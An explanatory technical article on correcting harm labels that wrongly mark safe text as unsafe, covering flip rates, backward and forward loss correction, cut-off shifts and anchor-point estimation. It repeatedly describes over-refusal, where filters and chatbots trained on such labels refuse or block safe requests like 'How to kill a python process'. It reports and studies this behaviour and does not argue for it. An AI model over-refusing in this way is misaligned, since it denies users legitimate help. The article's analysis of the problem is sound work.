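# Correcting harm labels that lean towards "unsafe": noise correction with class-wise flip rates and small sets of verified labels

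## Why harm labels lean towards "unsafe" and what correction tries to do

A harm label records whether a piece of text, such as a request to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply, is safe or unsafe under some policy. Developers use harm labels to train filters that screen language models' inputs and outputs, to teach the models what to refuse, and to evaluate both the filters and the models. Some of the labels are wrong, and often much more safe text is marked unsafe than unsafe text is marked safe. A model trained on such labels learns to refuse too much. Label-noise learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with training on partly wrong labels, has methods for correcting this kind of lean without identifying each wrong label. These methods require the rate at which safe text is labeled unsafe and the rate at which unsafe text is labeled safe.

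### How a harm label comes about

A harm label starts from a policy, a written account of what counts as harmful. A labeler applies the policy to a text, and the result is then reduced to "safe" or "unsafe". The labeler may be a person, as in *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a set of test prompts for language models. Three trained annotators marked 3,000 model responses as unsafe or not, and were told to apply the written guidelines rather than their own opinions. All three agreed on 92% of the responses, and the majority decided the rest.

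The labeler may also be a classifier trained on earlier labels, or a general language model with the policy in its prompt. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) combines language models into one labeler. One model argues that a response breaks the policy, another defends the response, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 3 for breach of policy and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe. Anyone who uses these scores to build a training set with only two labels must mark the borderline cases as either safe or unsafe.

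Labelers often disagree, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons: annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out wrongly, the policy's wording is ambiguous, or people hold different views of what is harmful. The paper illustrates the first with a common mistake. Many datasets store a request and a reply under a single label, and an annotator who should judge the reply may judge the whole exchange and mark a polite refusal of a harmful request as unsafe. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a dataset for training safety filters, used a jury of language models to correct this error. Where annotators had marked a conversation unsafe, the jury decided whether the reply itself was harmful.

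### Why the errors lean one way

The most obvious reason labels lean towards "unsafe" is that a labeler who passes a dangerous text may have to answer for an injury, while one who blocks a harmless text has at worst annoyed a user. If the labeler counts a missed harm as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag every text with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, because at 10% the expected losses from passing and flagging are equal. Training then treats every flagged text as harmful, even though the labeler only judged the chance to be above 10%.

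Scoring rules also push labels towards "unsafe". Suleymanov and colleagues note that developers judge moderation systems mainly on how few harms they miss, and they report the F2 score, which weights recall (the share of unsafe texts caught) twice as heavily as precision (the share of flags that are right). By this formula, a classifier with an F2 score of 0.85 can raise almost five new false alarms for each extra harm it catches and still improve its score. If that classifier then labels training data, its false alarms become wrong "unsafe" labels.

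Doubtful cases can also tilt labels towards "unsafe". Annotators for *AEGIS* (2024), Nvidia's dataset and family of safety filters, could mark a text "Needs Caution", and the paper calls over-defensiveness a big problem in safety systems. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) reports that one of the filters was trained with ambiguous texts counted as safe and two with them counted as unsafe, while evaluation always counts them as unsafe. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators scored replies on a scale up to 10 and were told to place anything between safe and unsafe "conservatively" in a middle band of 5 to 6, where a review could pick it up. That is sensible as long as the review happens and the scores are kept. If someone later counts every score of 5 or more as unsafe, all the replies in that band will be labelled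 "unsafe".

Rules for combining judgements can by themselves make labels lean towards "unsafe". Under the annotator guidelines in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a whole response is unsafe if any part of it is, and Oesterling and colleagues likewise count a single policy violation as enough. This is reasonable, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. A labeler who tests a safe text against ten clauses, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each, will flag it 18% of the time.

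The same arithmetic applies to several annotators. In an invented example, three annotators err independently, each flagging 7% of safe texts and missing 27% of unsafe ones. If one flag is enough to label a text unsafe, they flag about 20% of safe texts and miss 2% of unsafe ones. If the majority decides, they flag 1.4% and miss 18%. Changing only the rule reverses the lean. Oesterling and colleagues describe majority vote as the usual practice, so this cause applies only where a project has chosen to let one flag decide.

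Automated labelers also tend to react to topic words. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier, traces the classifier's genuine false alarms mainly to trigger words in harmless contexts. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that take spoken requests, compared a language-model judge with human annotators. The safe responses that the judge wrongly flagged all clearly refused the request, then added harmless material on the same topic, such as why the request is dangerous or what the person could do instead. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), human reviewers disputed an automated judge's "unsafe" verdicts far more often than its "safe" ones.

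Harm labels do not always lean towards "unsafe". The MLCommons guidelines also tell annotators not to flag a response merely because it is not clearly safe. Annotators for *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a benchmark on mental-health crises, applied clinical caution by withholding a risk label unless the signs were clear. Suleymanov and colleagues found benchmark items wrongly labelled "safe", including a reply that recommends cinnamon and raw egg for diabetes. The direction and size of the lean depend on who labelled the data and under which instructions, so a correction has to start from figures for the specific labels being corrected.

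### Terms and a running example

An example's *noisy label* is the label on record, which may be wrong. A *gold label* (or trusted label) is one that somebody has verified carefully enough for others to treat it as true. If a tired annotator marks a question about kitchen knives as unsafe and a careful panel later marks it safe, the first label is noisy and the panel's is gold.

A label is "true" only relative to a stated policy. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which introduces an image-moderation model, relabelled part of a public benchmark under its own policies, and the number of unsafe examples fell substantially. Some of the old labels were false alarms under the new policies but may have been correct under the policy that the original annotators followed.

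In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10,000 prompts, of which 8,000 are truly safe and 2,000 truly unsafe. The *over-flagging rate* α is the probability that a truly safe example is labeled "unsafe", and the *miss rate* β is the probability that a truly unsafe example is labeled "safe". Here α is 0.20 and β is 0.02. *Conservatively biased labels* are harm labels whose α is well above their β, as in this example.

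| | Labelled safe | Labelled unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 6,400 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Truly unsafe | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Total | 6,440 | 3,560 | 10,000 |

Dividing each of the first two rows by its total gives the *transition matrix* T, which contains the probability of each recorded label given the true class. The safe row is 0.80 and 0.20, and the unsafe row is 0.02 and 0.98. With two classes, α and β determine all of T.

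Of the 3,560 prompts labeled unsafe, 1,600 (45%) are actually safe, while only 40 of the 6,440 prompts labeled safe are actually unsafe. The overall accuracy of 83.6% obscures this difference because most of the prompts are safe, and 6,400 of them are labeled correctly. Accuracy also ignores the direction of errors, so a labeler who never raised a false alarm but missed 1,640 of the 2,000 unsafe prompts would have the same accuracy.

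Two datasets with the same α and β can differ in where the errors fall. Under *class-conditional noise*, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For example, an annotator who accidentally mislabels one in five safe prompts, regardless of their text, produces this kind of noise. Under *input-dependent noise*, the chance also depends on the text. The judge that Lin and colleagues tested produced this second kind, since its false alarms clustered on refusals that stayed on a dangerous topic. They describe the errors as a systematic bias, not random noise.

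Input-dependent noise tends to concentrate on *borderline examples*, which are safe texts that resemble harmful ones or texts on which careful judges may disagree. An example of the first kind is "How can I obtain an official bank statement?", which Lin and colleagues wrote as the harmless counterpart to a request for help with a fake one. Personal accounts of past self-harm are an example of the second kind, and *GLiGuard* notes that there is no clear consensus on whether they are unsafe.

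Even gold labels are unreliable for hard prompts. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and 27.5% received a different safe-or-unsafe label. Agreement among the new annotators was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers chose prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong, so the 27.5% applies to hard cases, not the whole dataset.

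### How a model comes to over-refuse

*Over-refusal* is a model's refusal of safe requests. Labels can affect refusals in more than one way. A developer may use them to train a filter that blocks whatever it predicts to be unsafe, or may pair every prompt labelled unsafe with a refusal and train the chatbot to imitate the pairs. In the running example, the second method would train the chatbot on 1,600 refusals of safe requests.

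Label noise shifts the probabilities that a filter learns. Given the text, the *clean posterior* is the probability that the true label is unsafe, and the *noisy posterior* is the probability that the recorded label is unsafe. A model trained on noisy labels learns the noisy posterior. Suppose careful judges would find a certain kind of prompt unsafe 40% of the time. With the rates above and class-conditional noise, these prompts get an unsafe label with probability 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60, or about 0.51. A filter that blocks anything above 0.5 would pass them if trained on clean labels, but blocks them if trained on the noisy ones.

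A plainly harmless prompt, with a clean posterior of 0, has a noisy posterior of 0.20 and still gets through. So if the noise were class-conditional and the threshold were one half, only prompts with a clean posterior between about 0.38 and 0.50 would be wrongly blocked. But cautious operators set thresholds below one half, and a threshold of 0.30 on the noisy scale blocks everything with a clean posterior above 0.13. More safe prompts may also be blocked if the errors cluster. Suppose 2,000 of the 8,000 safe prompts are borderline and have an over-flagging rate of 65%, while the other 6,000 have a rate of 5%. That makes 1,300 + 300 = 1,600 false alarms, so α is still 0.20. But a typical borderline prompt is now labelled unsafe more often than not, and a model that fits these labels well will refuse it at any ordinary threshold.

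Over-refusal shows up mainly on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question with an alarming verb, and notes that training a model to reject more toxic prompts can also make it reject more of these lookalikes. General benchmarks can miss much of this effect. When Lin and colleagues added a defensive instruction to one audio model, its refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2.6% on a general benchmark, but from 21.6% to 63.6% on safe questions that were each written to resemble a harmful one. An instruction caused that rise, not labels, but a general benchmark can miss over-refusal caused by labels in the same way.

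Over-refusal also has causes other than wrong labels. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to cues that harmless requests share with the harmful training examples, such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" in questions about databases. Adding 248 harmless examples built around those cues balanced safety and helpfulness better than adding about 22,000 general-purpose ones, which left the models refusing a great deal. A training set with too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can therefore produce over-refusal even when every label is correct, and adjusting for α does not add the missing examples. Over-flagging worsens the shortage by labelling as unsafe the examples of this kind that a dataset does have.

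### What correction promises

Correction aims to train a model on noisy labels so that it learns what it would have learned from clean ones, using α and β but without knowing which labels are wrong. In the running example, the labels flag 35.6% of the prompts. Subtracting the 20% that would be flagged if every prompt were safe and dividing by 0.78 (1 − α − β) gives 20%, the true share of unsafe prompts, without identifying any of the 1,600 false alarms. With the same aim, forward correction uses T to adjust the model's predictions, and backward correction uses it to adjust the training losses. Gold loss correction first estimates T from a small set of gold labels. The result depends on accurate rates. A developer who believed α was 0.10 would compute a true share of 29%. A single α for all safe text also describes the labels poorly, because their errors are concentrated in borderline text.

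Several kinds of evidence bear on whether correction works as promised. Theorems describe what it achieves when the flip rates are known, and sampling calculations show how precisely those rates can be estimated from a given number of verified labels. Researchers have also deliberately corrupted clean datasets to see how much a correction recovers, audited real harm labels to measure their errors, and tried corrections on toxicity and safety data. Weak-to-strong experiments, which train a capable model on a less capable model's labels, bear on whether many cheap labels are worth more than a few verified ones. The main question in most of this work is how accurately the flip rates can be estimated and how many verified examples that takes, especially for borderline cases.

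## What the theorems guarantee when the flip rates are known

If a developer knows α and β exactly and the noise is class-conditional, training on noisy labels can lead to the same model as training on clean ones, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* for two corrections, which they named backward and forward. Both change only the loss, the measure of how badly a prediction fits a label, which training is meant to reduce.

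### Backward correction

For any given prediction, let ℓ(safe) be the loss if the label is "safe" and ℓ(unsafe) the loss if it is "unsafe". The developer would like to charge ℓ(safe) on every truly safe prompt, but cannot see which prompts those are. Backward correction therefore uses two new losses, ℓ′(safe) for a recorded "safe" and ℓ′(unsafe) for a recorded "unsafe", which average out to the right amount. A truly safe prompt has a recorded "safe" with probability 1 − α and a recorded "unsafe" with probability α. For a truly unsafe prompt, the probabilities are β and 1 − β. The new losses must therefore satisfy two equations:

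(1 − α) ℓ′(safe) + α ℓ′(unsafe) = ℓ(safe)

β ℓ′(safe) + (1 − β) ℓ′(unsafe) = ℓ(unsafe)

The solution is:

ℓ′(safe) = [(1 − β) ℓ(safe) − α ℓ(unsafe)] / (1 − α − β)

ℓ′(unsafe) = [(1 − α) ℓ(unsafe) − β ℓ(safe)] / (1 − α − β)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) gave this two-class result in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, and *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) treats it as one case of inverting a known corruption. Patrini and colleagues extended it to any number of classes by multiplying the list of losses by the inverse of T. In their one-line proof, averaging over the noisy labels multiplies the corrected losses by T, which cancels the inverse and leaves the original losses. T must therefore have an inverse, which for two classes means that α + β must not equal 1. If α + β = 1, safe and unsafe prompts receive "unsafe" labels equally often, so the labels hold no information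 about the truth.

With α = 0.20 and β = 0.02, the weights in the running example are:

| Recorded label | Weight on ℓ(safe) | Weight on ℓ(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.256 | −0.256 |
| Unsafe | −0.026 | 1.026 |

The correction barely changes the loss for an "unsafe" label, even though 1,600 of the 1,640 errors are among those labels. False alarms and real harms have the same "unsafe" label, so the correction uses the "safe" labels to offset the false alarms. Suppose 100 plainly safe prompts of one kind have 80 "safe" labels and 20 "unsafe" ones. The 20 "unsafe" labels add 20 × 1.026, or about 20.5 units of ℓ(unsafe), and the 80 "safe" labels subtract 80 × 0.256, the same amount. This leaves 100 units of ℓ(safe), as clean labels would. Over all 10,000 prompts, the weights add up to 8,000 on ℓ(safe) and 2,000 on ℓ(unsafe), the true sizes of the two classes.

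### Forward correction

Forward correction keeps the usual loss but converts the network's prediction before comparing it with the recorded label. If the network gives a prompt probability q of being unsafe, the converted prediction is α + (1 − α − β)q, the probability that a labeler with the known flip rates would record "unsafe". In the running example, a q of 0 becomes 0.20 and a q of 1 becomes 0.98. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses q itself.

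The proof relies on the fact that cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is proper, which means that its average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency of the label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the converted prediction therefore converges to the noisy posterior, which is α + (1 − α − β)p, where p is the clean posterior. The only q that converts to this value is p, so the network learns the clean posterior without seeing a clean label or inverting T.

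Forward correction mainly discounts "unsafe" labels to which the network assigns a low probability, whereas backward correction mainly adds weight to "safe" labels. For example, if the network gives a prompt a 5% chance of being unsafe and the recorded label is "unsafe", plain cross-entropy would raise the prediction sharply. Under forward correction the update is about a sixth as large, because at the known rates about four in five such labels would be false alarms. If the network instead gives a 95% chance of being unsafe and the label is "safe", the update is about two thirds as large as under plain cross-entropy.

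### Unbiasedness and its price

Backward correction is *unbiased*, meaning that for every model, the corrected loss averaged over the label noise equals the clean loss. Forward correction guarantees only that the same model minimizes both losses. Patrini and colleagues call this the weaker property, and the difference matters whenever training falls short of the ideal minimum. With an unbiased loss, a developer can use noisy labels to compare two filters, decide when to stop training, or pick the best member of a limited family of models, even if none of them fits the clean posterior exactly.

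An invented example shows how forward correction can rank two filters in the wrong order. Filter X gives every truly safe prompt a 50% chance of being unsafe. Filter Y gives 90% of these prompts a 0.1% chance and the other 10% a 99.99% chance. With clean labels, the average cross-entropy on these prompts is 0.69 for X and 0.92 for Y, so X scores better. The backward-corrected loss has the same averages, but the forward-corrected averages are 0.82 for X and 0.76 for Y, so Y scores better. This happens because forward correction caps the penalty for a confident mistake: even a certain prediction of harm is converted to a prediction that allows a 2% chance of a "safe" label. Neither filter minimizes the loss, so the reversal does not contradict the theorem.

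The corrected loss is unbiased because some of its terms have negative weights. For a "safe" label, it includes the term −0.256 × ℓ(unsafe), and under cross-entropy ℓ(unsafe) grows without limit as q approaches 0. The loss for that label therefore falls towards minus infinity as the network becomes more certain that the prompt is safe. If many similar prompts carry both kinds of label, the "unsafe" ones counteract this. But each prompt usually has only one label, and a large network can memorise its training set, so it can lower the training loss indefinitely by becoming more certain of whatever label it was shown, including false alarms.

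With cross-entropy, backward correction produces the same updates as training with targets of −0.256 for "safe" and 1.026 for "unsafe" instead of 0 and 1. No probability can equal those targets, so the updates never shrink towards zero as they do in ordinary training. Natarajan and colleagues state their formula for bounded losses, and cross-entropy is bounded only if something limits how confident the model can be.

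The instability depends heavily on the model. Natarajan and colleagues proved that the corrected versions of the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), the squared loss and the Huber loss are still convex in the model's score, so a linear classifier trained with any of them can't get stuck in a false minimum. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, does not stay convex when corrected. Patrini and colleagues showed that for networks built from ReLUs, a common and simple type of unit, backward correction leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged at every point, which helps optimisation but does not prevent memorisation.

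The weights also grow quickly as α + β approaches 1. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, a "safe" label has weights of 7 and −6. Patrini and colleagues suggest blending T with the identity matrix (the T of a perfect labeler) before inverting it, which shrinks the weights but means the corrected loss is no longer exactly unbiased. In their experiments, forward correction usually did better. They attribute this to numerical trouble or harder optimisation, since both theorems give the same optimum with infinite data. Forward correction can also overfit finite data, even when T is exactly right, as Toner and Storkey (2023) point out in *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction*.

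### How much data the noise costs

The statistical drawback of backward correction is that it makes the training loss more sensitive to each flipped label. Subtracting the second of its two equations from the first shows that the gap between ℓ′(safe) and ℓ′(unsafe) is the gap between the original losses divided by 1 − α − β. In the running example, a single flipped label therefore moves the corrected training loss 1.28 times as far as it would move the plain one.

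The error bound of Natarajan and colleagues contains the same factor. They consider the model with the lowest corrected loss on n noisy examples, and compare its clean loss with that of the best model in the same family. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

4 L′ R + 2 √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family can fit random labels. L′ is the fastest rate at which the corrected loss can change with the model's score. It is at most 2L / (1 − α − β), where L is the same rate for the original loss. For linear models with bounded weights, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To keep the first term constant as noise increases, n must therefore grow with the square of 1 / (1 − α − β).

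| α | β | 1 / (1 − α − β) | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.28 | 1.6 times |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 4 times |
| 0.65 | 0.02 | 3.03 | 9 times |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 100 times |

Because the bound is an upper limit, the last column shows how fast the number of labels needed grows, not how many a project will need. By this measure, the 10,000 noisy labels in the running example are worth about 6,100 clean ones, a modest loss if noisy labels are cheap. Learning from a group of prompts with an over-flagging rate of 65% takes many more labels.

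### Correction as a shift of the cut-off

The noisy posterior equals α + (1 − α − β) × the clean posterior, so as long as α + β is below 1, it rises whenever the clean one does. A filter that has learned the noisy posterior therefore ranks prompts in the right order, and only its cut-off is wrong. To match a cut-off of 0.5 on the clean posterior, it needs a cut-off of (1 + α − β)/2 on the noisy one, which is 0.59 in the running example. Natarajan and colleagues derived this cut-off, and Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the ranking result for a wider class of corruptions.

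So a developer whose filter estimates the noisy posterior well can correct it without retraining. The same conversion works for any other cut-off, so a cautious 0.10 on the clean scale becomes 0.278 on the noisy one. Leaving the cut-off at 0.10 on uncorrected scores would block every prompt, because the noisy posterior never falls below α, here 0.20. A chatbot trained to imitate refusals has no explicit cut-off to move, so the correction has to go into the loss.

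Natarajan and colleagues also build the shift into training through positive weights. In the running example, mistakes on prompts labelled "safe" have weight 0.59 and mistakes on prompts labelled "unsafe" have weight 0.41. For a truly safe prompt, the expected loss is then 0.80 × 0.59, or 0.472, for predicting "unsafe" and 0.20 × 0.41, or 0.082, for predicting "safe". The wrong answer adds 0.39 to the expected loss, and it adds the same amount for a truly unsafe prompt. The weighted error on noisy labels is therefore 0.39 times the clean error plus a constant, so the two have the same minimiser. This version avoids negative weights and works with the hinge loss, but it is designed only to give the right decision at one cut-off, not a correct probability.

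Some comparisons between filters do not require the flip rates, such as comparisons by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Menon and colleagues show that the AUC measured on noisy labels is a straight-line function of the true AUC. The line depends on the share of wrong labels within each recorded class, which in the running example is 45% for "unsafe" and 0.6% for "safe". (Menon and colleagues call these shares α and β, so their symbols do not mean flip rates.) A filter with a true AUC of 0.95 would score about 0.745 on these labels, and a perfect filter only 0.772, so a developer who mistook the measured AUC for the true one might discard a good filter. But the better of two filters still has the higher score, given enough test data.

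The same holds for balanced error, the average of a filter's false-alarm rate and its miss rate. To minimise it, the developer sets the cut-off at the share of prompts labelled "unsafe", here 0.356, without needing α or β. This corresponds to 0.20 on the clean scale, the true share of unsafe prompts. Menon and colleagues show that, if the corruption can take any form, balanced error is essentially the only measure for which the right cut-off can be found without knowing the flip rates. The developer needs those rates for ordinary accuracy, or for any stated trade-off between missed harms and false alarms.

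### When borderline prompts have a rate of their own

Everything so far assumes class-conditional noise. That assumption fails in the version of the running example with two groups of safe prompts, where 6,000 clear prompts are flagged at a rate of 5% and 2,000 borderline ones at 65%, although α still averages 0.20. We assume a miss rate of 2% throughout and that all 8,000 prompts are certainly safe under the policy, so each has a clean posterior of 0.

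| | Clear safe prompts | Borderline safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy posterior | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| No correction (cut-off 0.50) | Pass | Block |
| One α for all safe prompts (cut-off 0.59) | Pass | Block |
| A separate α for each group | Pass (cut-off 0.515) | Pass (cut-off 0.815) |

The correction with a single α still classifies all 2,000 borderline prompts as unsafe. Moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.59 changes the result for certainly safe prompts only if their own over-flagging rate lies between those two figures, and the borderline group's rate is 0.65. Correcting the loss instead of the cut-off also fails. Forward correction estimates the probability of harm, q, by solving 0.20 + 0.78q = 0.65, so the network learns to give these safe prompts a probability of 0.58. With the borderline group's own rates, the equation becomes 0.65 + 0.33q = 0.65, and q is 0.

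Raising the single cut-off further would not solve the problem, because the noisy posterior now ranks some prompts in the wrong order. A prompt outside the borderline group that careful judges would find unsafe 60% of the time has a noisy posterior of 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.60, or 0.61, which is lower than the 0.65 of a borderline prompt that is certainly safe. A cut-off just above 0.65 would pass these safe borderline prompts, but it would also pass prompts outside the group that have up to a 64% chance of being truly unsafe.

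Some kinds of dependence on the text do less damage. Toner and Storkey describe a labeler who makes few errors on typical examples of a class and many more where the clean posterior is close to one half. If the chance of an "unsafe" label still rises whenever the clean posterior does, the ranking stays the same and a single cut-off still works, though the formula for class-conditional noise no longer gives the right one. The two-group example is worse because prompts with the same clean posterior have different noisy posteriors depending on their wording.

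To use separate rates, the developer needs a way to recognise borderline prompts from the text alone. The group has to include the unsafe prompts that look like them, since the true class is what the filter has to predict. Noise within the group must again be roughly class-conditional. Because 1 − α − β is only 0.33 for this group, it needs about nine times as many labels as clean data would, by the bound above. The group also needs its own estimate of α, which requires verified labels on borderline prompts in particular.

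### The case for ignoring the noise

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, defend training on noisy labels without correction. They allow the noise to depend on the text and measure how much information the noisy labels still carry about each example. For two classes, their *relative signal strength* is (noisy posterior − ½) / (clean posterior − ½), or zero if that ratio is negative, which happens when the most likely recorded label differs from the most likely true one.

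Suppose the signal strength exceeds some level κ on all but a fraction ε of the examples. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error of plain training exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most ε, plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/(κ√n). They also prove that, with two classes, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 plus a similar term. In the worst case, plain training is therefore close to the best possible.

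This is consistent with the correction theorems. The worst case covers every noise pattern with the same ε and κ, and these patterns cannot be distinguished from noisy labels alone. Knowing T rules most of them out. In the running example with uniform noise, the signal strength is 0.6 for a plainly safe prompt and 0.96 for a plainly unsafe one. It falls to zero only for clean posteriors between about 0.38 and 0.50, which are exactly the prompts that raising the threshold to 0.59 recovers. In the two-group example, it is zero for all 2,000 borderline prompts, a fifth of the data. Plain training gets all of them wrong, and the theorem shows that no method can guarantee less than 10% excess error without further information, such as separate flip rates for the two groups.

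Given enough data, plain training reaches the ideal classifier when the noise leaves the most likely label of every text unchanged. Zhu and colleagues give exact conditions for this. If every text is unambiguously safe or unsafe, the over-flagging rate and the miss rate only need to be below one half for every text. A uniform α of 0.20 easily meets that condition, and quite uneven noise would too. If some texts are ambiguous and nothing more is known about them, the two rates must be equal for each text, though they may differ from one text to another. Conservatively biased labels fail this condition by definition, because their rates are unequal. Both conditions are likely to fail on borderline prompts, since careful judges may disagree about them and a cautious labeler may flag most of the safe ones.

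The result also concerns accuracy, which counts a false alarm and a missed harm equally. It does not support applying a stricter cut-off, such as 0.10, to uncorrected scores. The upper bound also assumes that training finds the model with the fewest errors on the noisy labels, and that the model family includes the best classifier for those labels. Neither is guaranteed in practice. Patrini and colleagues cite earlier work in which even mild, symmetric noise made simple linear models perform about as well as random guessing.

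Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that large networks trained end to end on noisy labels tend to overfit. They recommend taking features from a model that learned without the noisy labels and training only a simple classifier on them. They tested this on CIFAR-N, a set of small photographs with real human labelling errors, using logistic regression on features from the image model DINOv2. Accuracy on the 100-class version was 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best of four specialised methods. On the noisiest 10-class labels, 40% of which are wrong, it was 95.7%, slightly below the best specialised method at 96.3%. Some of this accuracy comes from DINOv2's features, since Zhu and colleagues also find that accuracy depends on feature quality.

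Their estimate of the signal strength on those noisiest labels is more relevant to harm labels. Although 40% of the labels were wrong, they estimated that at most about 4% of the images had zero signal, because the errors were spread out enough that the correct class was still the most likely label for nearly every image. The two-group example has far fewer wrong labels, 16.4%, but its zero-signal share is 20% because most of its errors fall on one kind of prompt. The performance of plain training on a real set of harm labels would therefore depend less on the overall error rate than on how much safe text has an over-flagging rate above one half.

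## Estimating the flip rates without verified labels

Developers rarely know α and β in advance, and they cannot work them out from noisy labels alone. Every method that estimates the rates without verified labels must therefore assume something about the data. For harm labels, these assumptions tend to fail on borderline prompts.

### Why many rates fit the same labels

With enough data, a developer can learn the noisy posterior of every prompt. But many combinations of α, β and the clean posterior p produce the same value of α + (1 − α − β)p, even under class-conditional noise. Each row below exactly reproduces the noisy posteriors of the running example with uniform noise, which are 0.20 for a plainly safe prompt and 0.98 for a plainly unsafe one.

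| Assumed α | Assumed β | Implied chance of harm, "plainly safe" prompt | Implied chance of harm, "plainly unsafe" prompt | Implied share of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1 | 29% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 36% |

In the last row, the labeler makes no errors, and one in five of the prompts that look plainly safe is actually harmful. Additional noisy labels would not help a developer choose between the rows, and neither would the forward-corrected training loss, because its minimum is the same for all three.

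The labels set an upper limit on each flip rate. A probability cannot be negative, so α cannot exceed the lowest noisy posterior among the prompts. For the same reason, β cannot exceed one minus the highest noisy posterior.

### Anchor points

An *anchor point* is an example that belongs to one class with certainty. If the data include a prompt that is certainly safe, its noisy posterior equals α, and the upper limit becomes the estimate. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2015) used this idea for two classes, and Patrini and colleagues extended it to neural networks with any number of classes. Their theorem requires an anchor point for each class and a network flexible enough to learn the noisy posterior accurately.

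The developer trains a network on the noisy labels with the ordinary loss and runs it over a large set of prompts, which need no labels. The prompt with the highest predicted chance of a "safe" label is the safe anchor, and its predicted chance of an "unsafe" label is the estimate of α. The prompt with the highest predicted chance of an "unsafe" label is the unsafe anchor, and its predicted chance of a "safe" label is the estimate of β. In most of their experiments, Patrini and colleagues used the example at the 97th percentile instead of the most extreme one. After estimating both rates, the developer trains again with a corrected loss.

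Patrini and colleagues call the noise estimator the bottleneck of their approach, and their results support this. In one test on film reviews marked positive or negative, they flipped 5% of the labels in one direction and 40% in the other. Using estimated flip rates instead of the true ones lowered the accuracy of forward correction from 80.9% to 73.0% on a simple network and from 84.7% to 84.2% on a recurrent one. On handwritten digits with 60% of the labels flipped in some classes, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 64.9%. The injected noise was class-conditional in all these tests, so the losses come from estimating the flip rates and not from a wrong noise model. For their largest dataset, a million photographs of clothing, they estimated the rates from 50,000 curated labels instead.

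Anchor points can fail when the chosen examples are not certain to belong to their assumed class. If the safest-looking prompts in the running example have a 5% chance of being harmful, the estimate of α is 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.05, or about 0.24. If the most harmful-looking prompts have a 90% chance of being harmful, the estimate of β is about 0.10, five times the true rate.

For conservatively biased labels, the more serious problem is that the method can underestimate α even when the anchors are perfect. In the two-group version of the example, with over-flagging rates of 5% and 65%, the prompts with the highest chance of a "safe" label all belong to the clear group, so the method returns an α of 0.05, although the average is 0.20. Using the 97th percentile makes no difference, because the 300th prompt from the top is still one of the 6,000 clear ones.

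The 5% figure is accurate for the anchors, but these are the safe prompts that the labeler gets wrong least often, so anchor points understate α whenever over-flagging is concentrated in borderline text. With α at 0.05, a developer would conclude that 33% of the prompts are unsafe, instead of 20%. Forward correction would give a safe borderline prompt a 65% chance of being harmful, compared with 58% using the correct average rate.

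### T-revision

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (Xia et al., 2019) introduced T-revision, which tries to work without true anchor points. It starts with the same first step, treating the most confidently predicted examples as approximate anchors and using them to estimate a provisional T. A new model is then trained on a loss that weights each example by the estimated clean probability of its recorded label divided by the noisy probability of that label. In the running example, an "unsafe" label on a prompt with an estimated 5% chance of being harmful has a weight of 0.05/0.24, or about one fifth. The last step trains the model together with a correction ΔT, which is added to the provisional T.

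Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested T-revision in a University of Sydney course project, *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* They used images of clothing in four classes, with 30% of each class relabelled as another. The standard method produced negative losses and did not train properly, so they tried two repairs. The first passes the adjusted matrix through a softmax, a function that turns any row of numbers into probabilities. This distorts numbers that are already probabilities (a row of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 becomes 0.38, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.19), and the relative error rose to 0.59. The second adds only a hundredth of ΔT and sets negative entries to zero. This lowered the relative error to 0.047, and the estimated flip rates were between 26% and 30%, compared with a true rate of 30%.

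Most of that improvement seems to have come from averaging. Single anchor-point runs had a mean error of 0.103, and averaging the ten estimated matrices reduced it to 0.048 before any revision. The revised matrices from ten runs also had nearly identical errors, which suggests that revision barely changed them from a common starting point. A developer with class-conditional label noise may therefore get a better estimate with little extra work by running the anchor estimate several times and averaging the results.

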